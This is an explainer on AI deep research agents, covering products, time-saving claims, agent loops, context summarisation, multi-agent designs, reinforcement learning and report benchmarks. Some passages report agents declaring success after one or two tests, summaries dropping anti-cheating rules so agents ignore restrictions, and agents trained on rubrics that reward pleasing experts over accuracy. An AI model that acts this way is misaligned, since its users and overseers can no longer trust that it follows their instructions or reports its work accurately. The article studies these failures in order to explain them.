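# Deep research agents: how they do days of knowledge work in minutes, and what that means for productivity

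## What deep research agents are and what "days of work in minutes" means

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans a search, reads many sources in repeated steps and writes a cited report, without a person directing each step. Google released its first in December 2024 and OpenAI in February 2025. Both companies promised hours of a person's research in minutes, and vendors have since made similar claims about work that takes people days, weeks or years. The size of the saving depends on which times one compares and how one estimates the time a person would have taken.

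A deep research agent is built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which writes by making one prediction after another. Current agents mostly use reasoning models, which developers have trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. A model by itself only produces text. It searches the web through tool calls, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is a language model that makes these calls in a loop until it reaches a goal or a limit. The question, the pages it has opened and its own notes must all fit in the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

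A search engine returns links and leaves the reading to the user. A chatbot answers in seconds, from what the model learned in training and perhaps a few searches. Now that chatbots can search too, the difference between them and deep research agents is less clear, and vendors tend to distinguish the two by speed and length. OpenAI describes search in ChatGPT as taking a few seconds and returning a concise answer, and deep research as taking several minutes or more and returning a long one. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a deep research task typically involves at least 20 passages of text and at least 10 queries, and at least one step of finding, processing or combining the information takes non-trivial reasoning. Commercial agents run many more searches than that. Google says in its developer documentation that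 a typical task for its Gemini Deep Research agent uses about 80 searches, 250,000 tokens of input and 60,000 tokens of output, and costs $1 to $3.

### From cited reports to general agents

Google released Deep Research on 11 December 2024 to paying subscribers of its Gemini chatbot. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) promised "hours of research at your fingertips in just minutes" and described how the system worked. It drafts a research plan, which the user revises or approves. It then searches for a few minutes, using what it finds to start new searches, and writes a report that links to its sources.

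OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) claimed that the agent "accomplishes in tens of minutes what would take a human many hours", and that a run takes 5 to 30 minutes. The agent used a version of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it on difficult browsing tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. At first only Pro subscribers had access, with up to 100 queries a month. By late April free users had five a month.

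Since an update on 10 February 2026, users have been able to connect the agent to other apps, restrict its web searches to sites they trust, watch its progress, and interrupt it with new instructions or sources. A user who notices after three minutes that the agent has misread the question can correct it instead of waiting for a useless report. The agent can draw on material in connected apps but does not change anything in them, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

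More general agents have dropped that restriction. In February 2026 the AI search company Perplexity launched Computer, which Semafor's *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super agent* described as able to create a website, write a report or generate a dataset from a description of the end product. Computer divides the assignment among sub-agents and picks a model for each part; at launch it used Gemini for deep research. Fortune (2026) reported that it runs in an isolated cloud environment while the user does other things. Perplexity claims it can run for hours or even months. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Work, which, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), produces spreadsheets, slides, documents and web apps, takes actions in connected software and can work on a project for hours. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) presented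 agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities". A cited report is one of several things such systems produce, and often a first step towards something else.

### The leading products and their running times in late 2026

Claude, from Anthropic, and ChatGPT, from OpenAI, have the strongest claims to being the best deep research agent, but their order depends on the test. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) compared three deep research products with Meituan's own system. On the team's in-house test, ChatGPT scored 76.6, Meituan's system 76.0, Claude 61.4 and Gemini 42.5, though Meituan isn't a neutral judge of a test that includes its own system. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the relevant knowledge on a topic a report covers. Claude Opus 5 came first of 16 agents at 57%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51% and o3 Deep Research,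 from OpenAI's 2025 generation, at 49%. Only three of the 16 were dedicated deep research systems; the others were models with search tools. Claude also came first in *RubricAtlas* (2026), a comparison of web research agents, under both of the judges that scored the reports. Rankings like these go out of date quickly, and OpenAI and Google already have newer models than the ones *DRBench Pro* tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

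Companies say a run can take up to an hour, but it can be much shorter. In October 2026 the podcast host Mikah Sargent timed four products on the same question, about rebates, tax credits and installers for a heat pump in a Sacramento house. The table compares his results, from TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026), with the companies' own figures. The company figure for Claude comes from Anthropic's 2025 announcement *Claude can now connect to your world*, and the one for Gemini applies to the version for developers.

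| Product | Company's figure | Sargent's test | Cleanup the report needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | 5 to 30 minutes (2025) | 4 minutes | Extensive |
| Claude Research | Up to 45 minutes (2025) | 5 minutes | Moderate |
| Perplexity Research | none found | 6 minutes | Light |
| Gemini Deep Research | Most within 20 minutes, at most 60 (2026) | 7 minutes | Heavy |

One question is not enough to rank four products, and the published write-up is AI-generated and reviewed by people. Still, the last two columns show no consistent relationship. The fastest of the four reports contained a serious mistake about the tax credit and needed the most repair. Sargent also ran ordinary ChatGPT with web search as a control. It took two and a half minutes, got the key facts right and needed almost no editing.

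Running time also depends partly on settings. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) introduced two versions of Google's agent, a quick one for people waiting at a screen and a slower, more thorough one for jobs such as overnight due diligence reports. *AgentTime* (2026) reports how long agents ran when users asked them to spend 5, 20 or 80 minutes on a computer-aided design task. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex software took 5.2, 20.6 and 80.8 minutes, while Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code took 13.4, 15.6 and 20.4. A short run may therefore reflect a fast system, an easy question or an instruction to finish quickly.

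### Three times for one report

Three measures of time are easy to confuse. Running time is the clock time an agent takes from request to result. Human-equivalent time is the measured or estimated time a skilled person would need to do the same task without AI. Remaining human time is the time a person still spends writing instructions, checking the result and fixing it.

In an invented example, an analyst would need 10 hours to write a report by hand. An agent produces a draft in 20 minutes, and the analyst then spends 2 hours checking and correcting it. Dividing the human-equivalent time by the agent's running time (600 minutes over 20) gives a 30-fold speed-up. Dividing it by the remaining human time (10 hours over 2) gives a 5-fold speed-up. If the analyst does nothing else while waiting for the draft, the whole job takes 2 hours and 20 minutes, and the speed-up falls to about 4.3-fold.

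All of these figures are correct, but different improvements change them. If the agent finished in 10 minutes, the first ratio would double to 60 and the second would stay at 5. If its drafts took only one hour to check, the first would stay at 30 and the second would double to 10. Faster checking is worth far more to an employer who pays the analyst by the hour.

The launch claims use the first ratio, which compares a person's hours with the agent's minutes. They leave out the time spent checking the output, although the vendors' advice implies that users will need to do some. OpenAI warned at launch that deep research could invent facts, might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. Google recommends that users review the citations to verify the sources.

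Claims about days and weeks are also ambiguous, because a process can take weeks without anyone working on it for weeks. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Work helped its sales staff build a proof of concept for a customer within 24 hours, a process that normally takes weeks. Some of that time was presumably spent waiting for a colleague to become free or for a request to reach the right person. Removing the wait helps the customer, but it does not save weeks of labour.

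### Where human-equivalent times come from

An agent's running time can be measured directly, but human-equivalent time, the time a person would have taken, usually has to be estimated because nobody writes the report by hand once the agent has written it. There are several ways to estimate it.

The most direct way to find out how long a task takes a person is to give it to people with the right skills and time them. Researchers use such timings to measure an agent's time horizon, roughly the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Timing people is slow and expensive, and the result depends on who is hired. Someone who writes reports on a subject every month will be much quicker than an equally able contractor who is new to it. Some people also give up or hand in poor work, and researchers have to decide whether to count those hours.

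Asking experts to estimate the time saved is easier than measuring it. When OpenAI launched its agent, it reported that specialists had rated it as automating "multiple hours of difficult, manual investigation". One example, a technical question about how glassy polymers absorb mixtures of gases, was labeled "Time saved on task: 4 hours". Nothing in the announcement indicates that anyone timed a chemist on the same question. OpenAI also chose which examples to display, and the scale on its chart of pass rates for expert-level tasks ends at 20%. A report that fails may save its reader no time. OpenAI also noted that pass rates were more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to its estimated hours, so a task that takes people a long time isn't necessarily hard for a model.

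A language model can also estimate how long a skilled person would have needed, given a description of the task or a record of the conversation. This is the only method practical for millions of conversations. But if the model consistently guesses too high or too low, adding more conversations does not correct the error, so its estimates need to be checked against timed human work.

Google calculated the hours saved in its 2024 claim differently. In a footnote, Citron explained that it compared the estimated time to read everything the agent browses with the average time the agent takes to generate a report. This overstates the savings by counting pages a person would have skipped after one glance, but understates them by leaving out the time a person would have spent searching, thinking and writing. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

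A rough calculation with Google's current figures shows how imprecise the method can be. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need about 13 hours to read 250,000 tokens of input. But Google also estimates that 50% to 70% of that input is cached, which generally means the system has already processed it. Excluding the cached text reduces the reading time to roughly 4 to 6.5 hours.

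The most striking claim is also among the hardest to check. According to NeuronFeed, a secondhand source, Perplexity compared more than 16,000 queries with benchmarks from McKinsey, Harvard, MIT and BCG and concluded that Computer had done 3.25 years of work for its internal teams in four weeks, saving $1.6 million in labour costs. That is the output of about 42 full-time people over those four weeks. If the two figures describe the same work, they imply a labour cost of nearly $500,000 per person per year, which is high enough to warrant checking the benchmarks.

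Suppose the 10 hours in the analyst's case were an expert's guess, and a colleague who was timed on the task would have finished in 4. The agent's speed-up falls from 30-fold to 12-fold and the person's from 5-fold to 2-fold, although neither the agent nor the checking has changed. If the task would have taken the colleague 2 hours, the person saves no time, yet the agent still looks six times faster.

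### Task, job, firm and economy

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Doing a single task faster can raise it, but the effect shrinks at each step away from the task.

Suppose the analyst works a 40-hour week, spending 10 hours on one such report and 30 on meetings, calls and other work the agent does not affect. If the agent cuts the report to 2 hours, the same week's work takes 32 hours. The analyst's output per hour rises by only 25% (40/32), even though the report takes a fifth of the time it used to. If analysts like this one supply a tenth of their firm's hours, the firm can produce the same output with 2% fewer hours, so its productivity rises by about 2%.

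Even the 2% assumes that the freed hours are used productively. The analyst may spend them on more reports, on better ones, or on going home early. More reports add to the firm's output only if clients want them and the people who approve and act on them can keep up. Across an economy, the result also depends on how many firms use the agents, how much of their work resembles report-writing, and whether workers whose hours are no longer needed find equally productive work elsewhere. Official statistics also miss some of the time saved, because they mostly count output that somebody sells or a government provides. If a householder has an agent research heat pumps, for example, the hours saved do not enter the figures for labour productivity.

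## How an agent turns a question into a report

Suppose a city's transport official asks a deep research agent how congestion charges (fees for driving into a city center at busy times) have affected traffic, air quality and shop sales. The evidence is spread across city reports, academic papers and news stories from several countries, and the cities measured different things in different years. The agent has to find these sources, keep track of what they contain and use it to write a report of a few thousand words with citations.

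### One run, step by step

It is unclear from the official's question whether to include low-emission zones, which also charge some drivers to enter a city. An agent can ask the official or guess. The developer version of Google's agent can ask the user to approve its research plan, but this step is off by default.

To plan, the agent splits the question into parts that a search engine can help with, such as which cities charge drivers, what traffic was like before and after, who measured it, and what else changed at the time. It then writes search queries for each part. The search tool returns a ranked list of results, with a title, web address and snippet for each. Models do not automatically write good queries. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that early agents for Claude's Research feature wrote long, specific queries that returned few results.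 The engineers instructed the agents to start with short, broad queries and then narrow them.

Snippets rarely contain enough detail, so the agent opens the most promising pages. Many pages are long and mostly irrelevant, so some systems filter them. In MiroThinker-1.7, an open research agent described in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026), a smaller model reads each page and returns only the evidence that matches the main model's request. This saves a lot of space in the main model's context, but the main model can't detect what the smaller one left out. Suppose a city's traffic fell after it introduced a congestion charge, but a bridge was also closed at the time. If the extract omits the closure, the report may attribute the whole fall to the charge.

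After each result, the model writes a short passage of reasoning that also serves as notes on what the page established, what is still missing and what to do next. Then it acts again. Engineers call this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing ReAct, and most research agents use some version of it.

An agent stops researching when its model judges that it has enough evidence, or when it reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time. Some of Anthropic's early agents started 50 sub-agents for a simple query, and others kept searching for sources that did not exist. Anthropic's engineers responded with rules of thumb, such as using one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact. Stopping too early also hurts the results. OpenAI reported at launch that its agent passed more expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls.

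The agent then outlines and writes the report, though some systems start drafting much earlier. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one such system, which carries a memory, a plan and a draft report from turn to turn and updates them as it reads.

An agent can add citations while it writes or afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 system handed the finished report and the documents to a separate citation agent, which looked for the places that needed a source. For *QUEST*, a family of open research agents, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model insert citations into finished reports, then used those reports to train the agents to cite as they write. A citation added afterwards may point to the page that best fits the sentence rather than the page the sentence came from.

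### The loop in formal terms

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce all this to three actions: search, fetch and stop. The agent starts with a question *q*. At step *t* it has a history *hₜ* = (*q*, *o*₁…*oₜ*, *a*₁…*aₜ₋₁*), which contains the question, everything the tools have returned (*o*) and every action so far (*a*), and it chooses the next action on that basis. A search returns the top *k* results, each with title, address and snippet. A fetch returns the content of one page. The documents accumulate in an evidence pool *D* = {*d*₁, …, *dₙ*}. After the agent stops, it writes the report

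*r* = *f*(*q*, *D*),

where *f* is the language model. Yu and colleagues ask three things of *r*: that the evidence in *D* supports it, that it reconciles sources that disagree, and that it covers what *q* asked for. A good report has to meet all three at once.

Under this formula, much depends on the search. If the agent never opened a page about Milan, anything about Milan in the report comes from the model's training, and no document in the pool can support it. A report can also match its evidence and still be wrong, because the first two conditions compare the report only with the pool. If the pool contains only press releases from city governments, a well-supported report will repeat those governments' view.

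The number of steps an agent takes varies a lot. Yu and colleagues found that one open agent averaged 42 to 62 steps per question across four sets of search questions with short answers. Lv and colleagues capped their agents at ten turns of up to five tool calls each, and the agents averaged 6 to 39 calls per report, depending on the model and the workflow.

Every step also makes the next one more expensive. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software sends it the whole history each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 90,000 tokens long after 45 steps, and the model has processed a total of 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 45), or about 2.1 million. Providers store the repeated part and charge less for it. Google gives a figure of 250,000 input tokens for a run with 80 searches. An agent that reread everything after every search would use more than that, so Google's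 agent must run many searches per step, discard much of what it finds, or both.

### When the evidence no longer fits

*REMORY* (2026) puts the context windows of current agents at roughly 0.2 to 1 million tokens. Google's research agent is at the upper end, with an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens. A long run can overflow even that, and models use their input less well as it grows. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems therefore start shortening the context well before it is full.

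The simplest remedy is to delete old tool results. MiroThinker-1.7 keeps all of its own reasoning and actions but only the five most recent results. The agent can still see that it opened a report on Stockholm and what it concluded from it, but not the report's text, so it has to reopen the page to check a number. If it reaches the step limit (200 or 300, depending on the test) without an answer, it discards everything and starts again from the question, up to five times.

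Summarizing is more common. It is the default in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). The agent pauses, a model writes a summary of the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary alone. This must sometimes fail, *KVMem* (2026) explains, because the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what later steps will need. Two different histories can shrink to the same summary, and the agent then cannot answer any question that depends on the difference between them. Suppose one page reports that traffic across the boundary of the charging zone fell by 20%, and the summary keeps only "traffic fell by 20%". When the agent later finds a figure for traffic inside another city's zone, it will compare the two as if they measured the same thing. It cannot catch the mistake because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026)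 points out, errors in a summary cannot be detected from the summary alone.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what summaries leave out when leading models work on long programming and machine-learning tasks. In one set of tasks, the instructions contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of them, and by the tenth about two were gone. Yet for the two models with million-token windows, scores hardly depended on how often the agent had to summarize. The researchers attribute this to the agents saving their progress in files they could reread, while the rules existed only in the context. In records of real users working with coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

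None of these tasks was web research, so the exact rates may not carry over, but the mechanism probably does. A research agent can reopen a web page, much as a coding agent can reopen a file, but if the official wrote "use only official statistics" and a summary drops that instruction, the agent has no other copy to check. It will then work as well as before but ignore the restriction.

External notes are meant to make the loss reversible. The research agent in *ACM* (2026) can call a tool that replaces part of its history with a numbered summary and saves the original messages to disk. The agent can later use the number to ask for details. The system never compresses the user's question, so any instructions in it stay intact. But the agent has to detect that something is missing before it looks, and it may not. When Salle and colleagues saved a full copy of the context to disk alongside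 the summary, results were no better than with the summary alone, and the older of their GPT models did worse on one benchmark.

Xie and colleagues use more structured notes. When the context passes a set size, a second model sorts what the agent has learned into three groups. Trusted claims are those the agent has checked against a source, untrusted claims are those other sources contradict, and uncertain claims are each listed with a page to visit or a search to repeat. The notes therefore preserve how sure the agent was, which an ordinary summary easily loses. But the agent reuses trusted claims without checking them again, so a false claim in that group is likely to stay there until the report is finished.

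### One agent or several

Another way around the limit is to divide the work among several agents, each with its own context window. Anthropic's account of June 2025, now mostly of historical interest, describes such a system. A lead agent thinks through the question and saves its plan outside the context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five sub-agents at once, giving each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits to its task. The sub-agents search independently and return their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to send out more. For the official's question, one sub-agent might research London, another Stockholm, and a third Singapore.

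On an in-house research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The single agent failed after a slow series of searches, while the team divided up the companies and found the answers. The question suits this design almost ideally because it requires many similar facts that can be found independently.

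By Anthropic's figures, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. This makes the 90.2% gain hard to interpret, because some of it may have come from the extra tokens. When Anthropic analyzed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Its engineers wrote that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. A fairer comparison would have allowed the single agent as many tokens as the team.

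Delegation also causes mistakes and delays. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" without more detail, one sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The sub-agents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent had to wait for the slowest one before continuing.

By January 2026 the company had become more cautious. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that these systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent, and recommends starting with one agent. Some teams had spent months on elaborate designs before finding that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well. Each handover loses context, because the agent that receives a summary doesn't see what went into it. Anthropic therefore advises dividing work only when each part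 can be done without the context of the others. Separate agents can find the traffic figures for London and Stockholm, but deciding whether the two cities measured traffic in the same way, which is the core of the official's question, requires context from both searches.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that working in parallel had cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries, but in 2026 it reported that multi-agent systems often take longer than single agents. The two reports use different baselines. Five sub-agents finish a given set of searches sooner than one agent doing them in sequence, but a team usually takes on far more searches than a single agent would. In 2026 Anthropic therefore named thoroughness, rather than speed, as the main benefit.

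### How training teaches a model to search

Instructions and tools have limits, so developers also train models specifically for research. MiroThinker-1.7 went through four stages of training. It first practiced single steps, such as writing a plan or summarizing partial results. It then learned to imitate complete runs by stronger systems. In the third stage, it compared pairs of runs and learned to favor the ones that ended in a correct answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning with live web searches.

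Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and scoring is easiest when the question has a short, known answer. A typical training question is "Which architect designed the house where J. D. Salinger lived for decades?" Answering it takes several searches, but checking the answer only requires comparing it with the stored name. According to Lv and colleagues, Search-R1, an early open system from 2025, learned to search from such scores. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model also from 2025, was designed for long searches and became the starting point for several later experiments.

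A common method, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same question several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. The advantage of attempt *i* is

*Aᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_G)/*G*,

where *R* is the reward and *G* the number of attempts. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, the average is 0.25. The two correct runs get an advantage of 0.75, which makes everything the model did in them more likely in future, and the six others get −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Training questions therefore have to be hard enough to fail and easy enough to solve sometimes. To make theirs harder, the MiroMind team started from an answer, built a chain of linked facts around it and replaced recognizable names with vague descriptions, such as "a royal residence in southern England".

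A report on congestion charges can't be checked against a stored answer. Xie and colleagues give two reasons why training on short answers is not enough. It rewards finding one fact, while a report has to combine and reconcile many, and a single right-or-wrong verdict doesn't show which parts were good. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a language model uses to score the report. DR Tulu, a 2025 open agent for long reports, learned from rubrics that changed during training. Xie and colleagues arrange the criteria for each task in a tree. For open-ended tasks, a model grader scores the agent's report and a reference report together, and the result is *J*(agent) / (*J*(agent) + *J*(reference)), where *J* is a report's weighted score. A result above 0.5 means the agent's report scored higher than the reference. A separate fact-checking reward is added to this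 result.

Lv and colleagues tried to learn from people what belongs in the rubric. They collected more than 5,000 research questions with two reports each, and at least three experts per pair chose the report they preferred. They then trained a model to write a weighted rubric for any new question. A rubric earned +1 if it gave the experts' preferred report the higher score and −1 if it did not, with smaller adjustments for format and general quality.

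On questions held back from training, the learned rubrics picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote on request and 48.8% for one fixed rubric for all questions, which is about chance. The experts agreed with each other on only 71.4% of comparisons, so there may not be much room for improvement. Training with the learned rubrics also improved Tongyi DeepResearch more, by 7.5 points on a 100-question benchmark, compared with 1.6 points for GPT-5's rubrics.

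However, these preferences contain little information about accuracy, because the researchers removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganized citations before the experts saw them. The experts then judged the rest on usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question. An agent trained on their choices learns to write reports that experts like, even if they aren't correct. This is a good argument for a separate fact-checking reward like the one in *QUEST*.

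### Checking during the run

A system can also check its work before it answers. MiroThinker-H1, released in March 2026 alongside version 1.7, does this with a local verifier and a global verifier. A model tends to take the next step it rates most probable, and on hard questions this can lead it to keep confirming its first guess. The local verifier works on single steps, prompting the model to explore alternatives and gather feedback before going on. The global verifier checks the whole chain of evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, it sends the agent back to find what is missing or try again. It then selects the answer with the most complete and reliable support.

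The MiroMind team tested the local verifier on 295 BrowseComp questions that version 1.7 often got wrong. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, and the average number of steps, including retries, fell from 1,185 to 211. Using questions the older version had failed on probably makes the newer one look somewhat better than it is, but that would hardly explain a drop of more than 80% in steps. Checking early apparently kept the agent from searching for a long time in the wrong direction.

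On all of BrowseComp, H1 scored 14.2 points higher than version 1.7. The published score of 88.2 used 64 times the base computing budget, and a quarter of that computing gave 85.9. The checks made almost no difference to long reports, where the factuality score went from 78.5 to 79.1 on 50 report-writing tasks. The global verifier is useful because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with an architect's name. But a report contains dozens or hundreds of separate claims, and the agent would have to go back to most of its sources to check them all.

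Verifier agents also tend to declare success after one or two tests pass, according to Anthropic, which recommends telling them exactly which checks they must complete.

### What a run costs and where the speed comes from

The official's question is roughly the size of the typical task that Google describes. The table below divides such a run into steps. Google gives the totals for searches and tokens, and everything else is a rough assumption. The agent is assumed to write 100 tokens a second, run 8 searches at once in 2 seconds, open 5 pages at once in 5 seconds, and need another 20 seconds to process what it reads. The person is assumed to take a minute per search and 5 minutes per page, and to draft 20 words a minute.

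| Step | Work done by the agent | Agent's time | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying and planning | 2,000 tokens written | 0.3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Searching | 80 searches, 16,000 tokens written | 3 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Reading and taking notes | 40 pages, 24,000 tokens written | 5 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Outlining | 8,000 tokens written | 1.3 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Writing the report | 6,000 tokens written (4,500 words) | 1 minute | 225 minutes |
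| Attaching citations | 4,000 tokens written | 0.7 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Total | 60,000 tokens written | 11 minutes | 10 hours |

Reading and writing account for about 70% of the time saved. Parallel searching matters little, because an agent that ran every search and opened every page one at a time would need about 16 minutes instead of 11, still far less than 10 hours. The agent spends most of its 11 minutes producing text, and only a tenth of that text is the report. The rest is planning, queries, notes and reasoning that the official may never see.

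Searches make up a large part of Google's estimate of $1 to $3 for such a run. Google charges $14 per 1,000 search requests after a free monthly allowance, so 80 searches cost $1.12. That is more than the low end of the estimate, which presumably assumes fewer searches or some free ones. For the more thorough version of the agent, Google estimates a cost of $3 to $7, with up to 160 searches, 900,000 input tokens and 80,000 output tokens.

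Individual runs can differ widely from these averages. One user of an earlier version reported that the same prompt used between 120,000 and 500,000 tokens, in a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Google Gemini Deep Research Costs*. The user found that asking the agent to limit its searches or sources did not reliably help.

The table doesn't include the official's own time. Reading the report once at 240 words a minute takes 19 minutes, which is longer than the agent took to research and write it.

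## How research reports are graded and what the scores show

Researchers test deep research agents in two ways. In some tests, they ask a hard question and check the agent's answer against a short, known one. In others, the agent writes a full report, which a model scores, usually against a rubric. Short answers mainly measure how well an agent finds information. Reports also show how well it selects, combines and explains that information, as the official asking about congestion charges needs it to do. The best agents now answer most of the short questions correctly. Their reports still omit or misstate much of what experts expect, though how much depends partly on the grader.

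### Tests with a short hidden answer

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions on subjects from politics to entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), OpenAI wanted questions that are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. It also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of its deep research agent could not solve them, so those systems started near zero by design. MiroThinker-H1 scored 88.2% in March 2026, which left about 150 questions on which a better agent could show an advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since claimed state-of-the-art browsing for a newer model. *BrowseMaster* (2025) describes GAIA, a test from 2023, as having 466 questions that require reasoning and general tool use as well as browsing.

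Running all of BrowseComp is expensive, so some teams use a sample. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* used 60 questions to develop an agent and another 60 to test it, and *BrowseMaster* used 200. Small samples make scores imprecise. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, chance alone can move its score by about 13 points either way on 60 questions, 7 points on 200 and under 3 points on all 1,266.

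### Scoring a report against a rubric

*DRACO*, a set of 100 tasks that Perplexity released in February 2026, shows how rubric grading works. Perplexity's researchers started with 1,000 real requests in English from September and October 2025. Users had shown dissatisfaction after each of these requests, which the researchers took as a sign of difficulty. A language model then removed personal details and made the requests more specific, for example by adding a professional role, an output format or more countries to compare. One request started as a string of keywords about industrial automation, robotics adoption and government initiatives. The final version covers Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025 in four numbered parts and lists the sources to prefer. The added detail makes grading fairer, but the agent no longer has to work out what a vague request means, which is one of the harder parts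 of the job.

Twenty-six experts, including medical professionals, attorneys and financial analysts, wrote the criteria with help from a language model. For each task, one expert typically spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting the rubric, and a second reviewed it. If Perplexity's own agent then scored above 90%, the first expert had to revise the rubric, which happened for about 45% of the tasks.

The finished rubrics average 39 criteria per task. About half concern facts that the report should state correctly, and the rest concern depth of analysis, presentation and citations. Each criterion has a weight. About one in ten describes a fault and has a negative weight, which can be as low as −500 for dangerous medical advice. A model grader decides whether the report meets each criterion, and "meeting" a criterion that describes a fault means having the fault. The score is

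score = 100% × Σ *mᵢwᵢ* / Σ max(0, *wᵢ*),

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i* and *mᵢ* is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if not. The denominator is what a perfect report would earn. Negative totals count as zero.

The table below applies this formula to an invented report for the official, using an invented rubric much shorter than a real one.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? | Points |
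|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the measured fall in London's traffic | Accuracy | 10 | No | 0 |
| Gives the measured change in Stockholm's air quality | Accuracy | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| States that the cities measured traffic differently | Accuracy | 10 | No | 0 |
| Presents a forecast as a measured result | Accuracy | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Explains why effects differ between cities | Analysis | 8 | Yes | 8 |
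| Has clear headings and a comparison table | Presentation | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Keeps a neutral tone | Presentation | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Cites the official evaluations | Citations | 6 | No | 0 |

The report earns 18 of 54 possible points, or 33%. It scores 100% on presentation but 0% on accuracy, where the points lost for the forecast cancel out those earned for the one correct figure. A reader new to the subject would notice the headings and tone but probably none of the factual problems.

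The weights are a matter of judgment. If the expert had doubled the two presentation weights, the same report would have scored 44%. *DRACO* therefore also includes an unweighted pass rate, which is the share of criteria the report satisfied, counting each fault it avoided as a criterion satisfied. This report's pass rate is 4 out of 8, or 50%.

Real agents show the same pattern in a milder form. Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came first with 70.5%. It scored 90.3% on presentation but only 67.9% on accuracy and 64.6% on citations. Google's agent had a wider gap, with 87.1% on presentation and 54.9% on accuracy. Longer runs did not always produce better reports. Perplexity's agent took about 4 minutes on average, while OpenAI's o3 agent took 30 and scored 52.1%. All of these systems now have successors.

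Perplexity built the test that its own product won. Some of its choices worked against that product, since it picked requests whose answers had disappointed its users and toughened rubrics that were easy for its agent. Other choices may have helped. The researchers rewrote requests to include the kind of context that tends to get good results on Perplexity, and they tested Claude as a plain model with search and code tools because Anthropic does not offer its research mode to developers. *MiroEval* (2026), from the makers of MiroThinker, also ranks their own agent first among 13 systems. More usefully, it finds that the ranking changes considerably depending on whether the score measures the quality of the report, its factual accuracy or the research process behind it.

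### Fixed documents and private files

The web changes constantly, so an agent that scores higher in June than in March may have improved or may have found better pages. *DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each of its 100 tasks its own fixed set of documents. Volunteers supplied real files, including images and videos. The researchers saved web pages that contained the necessary evidence, then mixed in irrelevant pages and pages that were outdated, one-sided or wrong. They wrote each question only after choosing the evidence, so they knew what a good report had to contain.

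They tested eight models from 2025 with document sets of different sizes. The table shows the results for the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Measure (%) | 64,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Key points found in the user's files | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| Key points found in the web pages | 55.3 | 41.8 |
| Necessary sources cited | 64.7 | 48.5 |
| Claims that the cited source supports | 87.0 | 82.1 |
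| Instructions followed | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Depth of analysis | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Average | 70.7 | 65.6 |

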